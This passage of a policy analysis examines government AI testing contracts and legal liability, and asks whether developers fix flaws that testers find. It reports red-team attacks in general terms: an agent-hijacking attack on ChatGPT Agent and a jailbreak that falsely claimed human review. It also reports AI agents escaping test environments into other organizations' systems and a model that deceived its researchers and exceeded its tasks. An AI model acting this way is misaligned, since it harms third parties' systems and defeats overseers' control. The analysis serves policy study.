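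In April 2026 the Court refused to extend that defense. A soldier wounded by a suicide bomber at an American base in Afghanistan had sued Fluor, the contractor that employed the bomber. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) reports that the Court voted six to three to let the case continue because Fluor was accused of breaking the military's instructions. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Hencely v. Fluor Corp. et al* quotes the Court as saying that contractors ordinarily have a constitutional defense only when someone sues them for "accomplishing what the Federal Government requested".

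A test is not such a request. The developer designs a commercial model for its own customers, and CAISI measures what the model can do. A 95 percent pass mark gives the developer a target but leaves the design to the developer. The developer would have a better argument if officials had ordered a particular design, such as a version with reduced safeguards for a cyber-defense team. A repair rule could also strengthen the developer's argument if CAISI prescribed the exact filter to install. CAISI would be safer describing the flaw and letting the developer choose the remedy. A developer that had hidden a known danger could lose the defense in any case.

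Federal approval can also protect a company through *preemption*, in which federal law displaces state law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued the maker of a heart catheter that burst during surgery. The FDA had approved the device after a detailed review, the company could not change the design without permission, and the statute barred states from adding different requirements. The Supreme Court held that the patient's claims could not proceed.

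A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court let a musician keep the damages she had won from a drug company after she lost part of her arm because of an injection. The FDA had approved the drug's label too, but Congress had not enacted a similar bar on state claims over prescription drugs, and the company could have strengthened its warning without waiting for permission.

The Court returned to the subject in June 2026 in *Monsanto v. Durnell*, holding seven to two that people could not sue over a missing cancer warning on a weedkiller label that federal regulators had approved without one (Hjelmaas, *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*). The law firm Dechert expects the reasoning to reach other products under similar statutes, including cosmetics and over-the-counter drugs. Another law firm's alert, *Supreme Court Reinforces EPA’s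 Primary Role in Pesticide Labeling* (2026), emphasizes that the decision applied an express preemption clause in the pesticide law.

No such clause applies to a purchasing test. The developer can sell its model to the public without passing, and it can strengthen the safeguards at any time, as Wyeth could have strengthened its warning, so a victim's lawsuit would not force it to break any federal rule. The developer would probably lose if it argued that taking, or even passing, a CAISI test had displaced state law.

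Congress could change this. Under the SAFETY Act of 2002, the Department of Homeland Security can certify antiterrorism products, and the seller of a certified product is presumed to have the government contractor defense, even for sales to private customers. A similar provision for AI would give developers a strong reason to submit to testing. It would also make it harder for victims to recover damages when a system passes by mistake, and the tests are not yet reliable enough to justify that.

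Even if a test result does not give a company a legal defense, it is still evidence. Meeting a government standard usually helps a company show that it took reasonable care, but it is not conclusive proof. A bad result could be very damaging. If CAISI reported that a model's safeguards stopped only 70 percent of attacks and the developer released the model anyway, a victim's lawyer would want to show a jury that report. An access-only condition creates this evidence just as a pass-fail condition does, so developers will care who can see the findings even when no contract depends on them.

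### Advertising a government test

NIST, the national measurement laboratory, has dealt for decades with misleading advertising by companies that mention its tests of their products. Under the current federal rule, eCFR's *Use of results or reports*, NIST's calibration and testing customers agree not to suggest that NIST endorses a product and not to use its results to persuade people to buy one. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) adds that a mention of a product in a NIST report "does not constitute endorsement or approval".

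NIST's terms for one research agreement also bar the company from implying that results for one item apply to similar items, or that NIST guarantees how an item will perform later. Those limits would suit AI, because a developer may update a model soon after CAISI has tested it. But NIST wrote this language for measuring instruments, so a testing clause should restate it for models. GSA contracts have also long barred suppliers from citing a contract in advertisements in a way that implies federal endorsement.

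Developers can suggest approval without making a false statement. When Anthropic launched an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, it announced that the American and British AI safety institutes had tested the model before release, but not what they had found. A customer could easily have assumed that the model had passed. The institutes published their results about a month later and described them as preliminary because the testers had had limited time and resources.

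Officials can give the same impression. After CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said in NIST's announcement that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. A rule that binds only suppliers would not stop a cabinet secretary from using test results to promote American products. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some officials had compared the administration's planned oversight to an "FDA for AI". The signed order disclaims any power to license models, but a customer who remembered the comparison could reasonably think a tested model had been through something like drug approval.

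The label "covered frontier model" is especially easy to mistake for a seal of approval. Tillipman warns against reading it that way and calls it "a classified risk label", since it marks a model with dangerous cyber capabilities. Yet she expects participation in testing to become a credential. No agency wants to be responsible for choosing a model that later causes a major attack. A buyer could cite the government's evaluation as proof that it had been careful, even if the evaluation had found problems.

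Under an access-only condition, the developer of a dangerous model can say "tested by the US government" as truthfully as the developer of a safe one. A claim that a model "passed" is more informative, but customers will give it more weight and may not notice that the test covered only one kind of attack. Publishing the results would help in both cases. Tillipman cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out the executive order. Without those assessments, customers have little besides the developer's own account. A contract could let a developer mention a test only if the developer named the model version and the dangers tested and linked to a public summary from CAISI.

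### Knowing of a danger and staying silent

Under an access-only condition, the government can learn that a model is dangerous but have no power under the contract to delay its release. Under state law, knowledge alone seldom creates a duty to act, so a person who sees a stranger in danger usually has no obligation to help. But under what lawyers call the Good Samaritan rule, someone who starts to help must take reasonable care, and may have to pay damages if carelessness makes the danger worse or if people are hurt because they relied on the help.

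The Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to the government in *Indian Towing v. United States* (1955), after a ship ran aground near a Coast Guard lighthouse whose light had allegedly failed. The Coast Guard did not have to operate a lighthouse there, but once it did and ships came to depend on the light, it had to take care to keep it working.

If nobody outside the government expects to hear CAISI's test results, the lighthouse comparison fits a regular warning service better than it fits the testing. Executive Order 14409 tells the Treasury Secretary to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to find software flaws and coordinate the distribution of patches. If a utility relied on the clearinghouse and stopped doing its own checks, and clearinghouse staff carelessly failed to pass on a warning, the utility would have a better claim than one that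 had never been promised anything. The discretionary function exception could still bar the claim.

That exception has protected official silence in much worse circumstances. From 1951 to 1962 the government tested nuclear weapons above ground in Nevada and gave people living downwind little warning about the fallout. A trial judge awarded damages to some of those who had developed cancer, but in *Allen v. United States* (1987) an appeals court reversed the decision because it considered the choices about safety and warnings discretionary. The victims had more success with Congress, which apologized in 1990 and set up a compensation fund. In Nevada the government had created the danger, whereas CAISI would only have discovered one, so CAISI's silence is even less likely to lead to damages, though it could still cause a scandal.

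Confidentiality terms can make CAISI less likely to disclose what it finds. NIST's template for research agreements (NIST, 2018) forbids the agency to disclose a company's proprietary information without written consent, unless the law requires disclosure. CAISI's finding that some safeguards fail might not count as the company's information, but a useful warning could reveal details that do. A testing clause should therefore state that CAISI can warn CISA and the organizations at risk without asking the developer.

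The drafter would then have to choose between "may warn" and "must warn within 48 hours". The first wording keeps the government's protection from liability but lets a nervous official delay. The second would get warnings out faster, but missing the deadline would break a mandatory rule and could expose the government to liability. The deadline seems worth that risk, because sending a warning is a simple task that CAISI can reliably perform, and a utility needs the warning before an attack.

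### One attack under each rule

Suppose that three months after the hypothetical developer releases its model, an amateur uses it to shut down a city's water pumps, and the city's utility loses $50 million. CAISI had reported on day 20 of its test that the safeguards stopped only 70 percent of such attacks.

**Under the access-only clause**, the utility has almost no claim against the government, because no rule required officials to act on the report. The utility has a much better claim against the developer, which knew about the weakness and released the model on day 31. The developer might tell the jury that the government raised no objection, but the contract gave the government no right to object. Congress would want to know who had read the report and why nobody told the utility. If CISA had sent a warning in time, officials would have a good answer for Congress, and the utility might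 have to explain why it had not acted.

**If officials obeyed a pass-fail condition**, agencies never used the model, but the attacker bought the commercial version. The utility again has no real claim against the government. The developer is in a slightly worse position because its model formally failed a federal test. Officials would avoid blame for buying the model but might face harsher questions about why the government protected its own staff from it and left everyone else free to buy it.

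If an agency had violated the pass-fail condition by buying the failed model without a waiver, the government's liability would depend on which copy the attacker used. If the attacker had used a commercial copy, the purchase would have made no difference to the attack. If the attacker had hijacked the agency's copy and used its access to reach the pumps, the discretionary function exception probably would not protect the decision to buy, and the government could owe some or all of the $50 million. The developer could also owe money.

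**If the developer had repaired the model and passed at 97 percent**, the attacker may have found one of the methods that still worked. The utility would have to argue that CAISI had broken a fixed testing procedure, since a reasonable choice of test would probably be protected. The developer could use the pass as evidence that it had been careful, and a jury might be persuaded. CAISI would get more blame here than in any of the other cases, because it had put its name to a result that people took to mean the model was safe.

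## Whether access without consequences changes what developers do

In the water-pump example, the developer knew its safeguards were weak and released the model anyway. An access-only condition allows that, so its value depends on how often developers act on bad results when no contract requires them to.

### How access alone could work

The simplest possibility is that testers find a flaw the developer had missed, and the developer fixes it because it also doesn't want criminals using its product. Records would show this if they gave the dates when the testers reported the flaw and the developer repaired it, and whether the developer's staff already knew about it. A repair already under way before the report would not count as an effect of the testing.

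A developer might also prepare because it knows outsiders will test its model. This is harder to detect, since a test that finds no flaws could mean that the developer fixed them beforehand or that the model never had any. Researchers could compare developers whose contracts gained a testing clause at different times and see whether each began testing more thoroughly once the clause applied.

If developers fear publicity, they should repair flaws faster when testers publish their findings than when testers report privately. If they fear stricter rules, they should invite more testing while officials are considering a mandate and less once the threat has passed. The timing of recent agreements fits the fear of stricter rules, because three developers joined CAISI's program in May 2026 while Washington was debating how to respond to Mythos. But Mythos also gave them other reasons to want help.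 OpenAI has since called for mandatory national requirements and shared safety bars for when development should slow or stop. That would be odd if it volunteered for tests only to avoid rules, though it may want to help write them.

### Repairs after government tests

The best-documented repairs appear in accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic each published on September 12, 2025, about their work with CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes an attack on ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's staff used early access to learn how the product worked and later attacked the released version. They found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker, then combined them with a hijacking attack, which takes control of an AI agent. The combined attack worked about half the time. An attacker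 could have controlled the agent's computer and posed as the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

This is good evidence that access can lead to a repair without the threat of a penalty. However, CAISI seems to have found the flaws after the launch. It would probably have missed them if its access had ended on launch day, even though the early access made the later attack easier to build.

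The British institute worked on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025 through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing its software, and to others by correcting how it enforced its policies or retraining parts of its filters. The institute judged that the whole system became substantially stronger. But OpenAI had turned off account bans for the testers and let them read its monitoring models' reasoning, so a criminal without those advantages would have struggled to find some of the same flaws.

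Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the two institutes' tests of the filters that protect its models from jailbreaks. The institutes tested several versions before the company deployed them on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and found weaknesses both before and after deployment. Testers got past an early version by falsely claiming that a person had already reviewed the material, and Anthropic patched the flaw. A more sophisticated jailbreak, which worked for many kinds of harmful request, led the company to restructure its safeguards instead of blocking that single method. Anthropic was still using another of the testers' jailbreaks to improve its safeguards when it published the account, which gives no repair times.

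Neither company mentions delaying, limiting or canceling a release because of the institutes' findings. The known repairs were mostly changes to filters and software around the model, which a developer can often make without missing a launch date. A flaw that required weeks of retraining would be a much harder test of whether developers act on findings voluntarily, but neither company describes one.

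The testers broadly agree with the companies. CAISI said later that month that the two posts described concrete security improvements resulting from its work, and UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits the developers with giving it the in-depth access it needed. Still, the companies and institutes chose to publish these cases, which reflect well on all of them. Only a few of CAISI's evaluations have a public record of what developers fixed afterward. A list of the findings that developers disputed or ignored would be more informative, but the companies and institutes did not publish one.

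The clearest changes to releases came from officials using other powers. The Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationalities in real time, so it turned both models off worldwide within hours. In PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, the Wall Street Journal reporter Amrith Ramkumar called this the first known case of the government telling a leading AI company that its models were not safe for the public. Transformer argues that the American system for vetting models has little influence over outcomes. That is a fair description of decisions about whether to release a model at all, but it understates the effect of the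 2025 repairs, which made products safer.

### Models released with little outside testing

Developers have sometimes given outside testers very little time, or no access before launch. Google told Time magazine in 2025 that it gave the British institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing the model in March, although it had signed an international pledge on AI safety the year before. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some testers had only days to test OpenAI's latest models, compared with months for GPT-4. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

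The pattern continued in 2026, when Apollo Research had too little time to assess Opus 4.6 and Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British institute. A developer that can choose how long testers have access has less reason to prepare for testing, because it can shorten that access if it expects a bad result.

These cases count against voluntary access much more than against an access-only contract term, because a developer that cut CAISI's time short would breach that term.

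### The agents that left their test environments

By September 2026, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organizations' systems without permission, according to Mascellino. The company disclosed three of them on July 30. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed incidents of their models reaching beyond test environments. Of the three companies, OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements with CAISI.

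The agreements did not prevent the incidents, but three companies are too few to tell whether access made such incidents less likely. Companies that monitor their agents closely will also find and report more incidents, so a longer list of disclosures may reflect better monitoring.

A pre-deployment test would have had trouble catching the problem, partly because the danger can arise before an access window opens. Developers run agents in their own test environments long before a model is ready to launch.

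The usual cyber tests measure how well a model can attack a network when told to. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the most cyber-capable American models completed an average of 28.5 of 32 steps in a simulated network attack. That is strong evidence that they could break into a weakly defended company. But the testers told the models to attack, and the experts who built the network included a route for attackers to follow. The score therefore does not show whether a model would attack a real system while doing something else.

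CAISI could look for that tendency by giving an agent an ordinary task in an environment with a deliberate gap and harmless decoy systems outside, but it might need many attempts. Suppose an agent leaves its environment once in every 1,000 tasks. Testers who ran 200 tasks would have about an 18 percent chance of seeing it happen at least once. A developer that ran 100,000 tasks during training should expect about 100 escapes.

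A test of the model would also not examine the developer's own test environment, from which the agents reached the internet. NIST has since announced key practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during training and evaluation, and the September accord covers some of the same controls. A contract could help more directly by requiring a developer to give CAISI its records of escapes and near misses along with the model.

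One Chinese model underwent a government test shortly before it escaped. On July 23, the two institutes reported that the safeguards on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks during their tests. It completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. In August, it escaped another organization's test environment and reached the open internet, according to a letter from Representative Ro Khanna (2026). The July findings were a relevant warning about what the model could do, but they did not predict that it would leave a test environment. Publishing them also did not keep the model off the market, since Moonshot had already begun releasing it and planned to let anyone download it within days.

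### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI confirmed on September 28, 2026, that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned an October launch and expected the model to be much better at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that, during internal testing, the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks.

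The decision shows that a developer will sometimes give up a release even when no government pass mark is required. It also shows that a company's own tests can find misbehavior that a short outside test might miss. Supporters of access-only conditions can fairly cite it as evidence that developers care about more than the launch date.

OpenAI's decision is weak evidence of how developers respond to government findings, because OpenAI was applying its own standard to its own results. It could lower that standard next time, and outsiders cannot tell how badly the model failed or whether an earlier model with similar faults had passed. The timing also made the decision easier. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, so it had new products to sell. Its president was about to sign the White House accord, and launching a model known to deceive its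 testers would have been embarrassing. A developer that had fallen behind its rivals and had nothing else ready might have decided differently.

### The halt to public assessments

Publishing a bad test result could penalize a developer even if the result had no effect on a contract. Publication would cost the government little, and the developer would have to worry about its commercial customers as well as its federal ones, who account for a tiny share of sales in the worked example. But the Wall Street Journal reported on June 9, 2026, that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials who halted CAISI's public assessments, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI was expected to continue testing and working with other agencies.

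Members of both parties objected to the blocking of CAISI's reports. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, asked the White House on June 26 to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", arguing that published findings help other researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. In August, Khanna, a Democrat, asked the Commerce Department to justify blocking the reports.

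ABC News's November report that the center had stopped publishing its research is too broad. NIST has posted assessments of three Chinese models: GLM-5.2 in July, Kimi K3 later that month, and GLM-5.3 after its release in August. It has also posted guidance on uplift studies and on incidents. But it has posted no new report devoted to an American model. The last one in NIST's list of the center's news was a joint test with the British institute in late 2024, so such reports had become rare long before the June order.

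CAISI's assessments of Chinese models do include some results for American models. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports a test of how far models can get in turning known browser flaws into working attacks. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2 percent, GPT-5.5 40.7, Opus 4.8 38.1 and GLM-5.2 21.4. CAISI ran that test with some of the American models' safeguards turned off. It also tested safeguards as the public would encounter them, but the American models in that comparison were GPT-5.5 and three versions of Opus, not Mythos Preview, whose abilities had worried officials.

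The tested American models answered fewer sensitive biology questions than GLM-5.2 did. Because the report makes American models look safer than a foreign rival, it puts little pressure on their developers to improve. But it shows that CAISI can publish scores without revealing how to carry out an attack, which weakens the security argument for keeping every result on American models private.

Other information about testing has also become harder to get. Transformer notes that in May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website on the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce key documents about the voluntary framework, after reaching an agreement in September with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued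 for records. Because the rules and most results are hidden, a developer that ignores a finding has little reason to fear that its customers will hear about it.

### What happens when testers publish

An audit of facial analysis software suggests that publicity can change products quickly. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well three companies' systems identified gender in photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They published each company's error rates by gender and skin type. All three systems made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women.

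Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), and added two companies that the original audit had not named. By then all three original companies had released new versions. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | Original audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
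| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

The auditors had no power over contracts, yet the companies they named improved a great deal. But the study cannot show how much of the improvement was due to publicity. The original audit did not include Amazon and Kairos, so they may also have been improving, from a worse start. The named companies also knew which kind of test they had done poorly on. IBM had reported an error rate of about 3.5 percent for its new system, but it used its own test with different settings, which is a good reason for outsiders to repeat a test after a repair.

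The repair was also good for business, since software that recognizes more faces correctly is a better product. But stricter safeguards on an AI model can annoy paying customers, so publicity would be less likely to persuade developers to add them.

Restaurant inspections are a closer comparison for adding publicity to an existing test. Los Angeles County already inspected its restaurants when it introduced letter grades for display in their windows in January 1998. Cities in the county adopted the grades at different times, and some did not at first require restaurants to display them, so Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie could compare scores and sales under different rules in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003). They found that inspection scores rose by about 5 percent where display was mandatory. Revenue rose by 5.7 percent at restaurants with an A and by 0.7 percent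 at those with a B, and fell by 1 percent at those with a C. They also compared hospital admissions with those in the rest of California and estimated that the grades cut admissions for food-related illness by 20 percent.

In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader used better data and found that the 20 percent drop in hospital admissions for foodborne illness did not hold up. A large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before the grades began, so admissions fell afterward regardless of the grades. Nearby counties that had not changed their grading showed the same apparent benefit.

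The restaurants' higher scores also probably overstate how much they improved. After the grades began, unusually many restaurants scored just high enough for an A, which suggests that inspectors were generous to those near the cutoff. AI testers could face similar pressure to be generous if a published score affected a company's sales.

If a contract relied on publicity, CAISI would need to do more than publish a score. It would have to test rival models the same way, change its questions regularly and retest a model after a repair. It would also have to give the developer time to fix a serious flaw before publishing it, but set a date on which it would publish the result even if the fix was unfinished.
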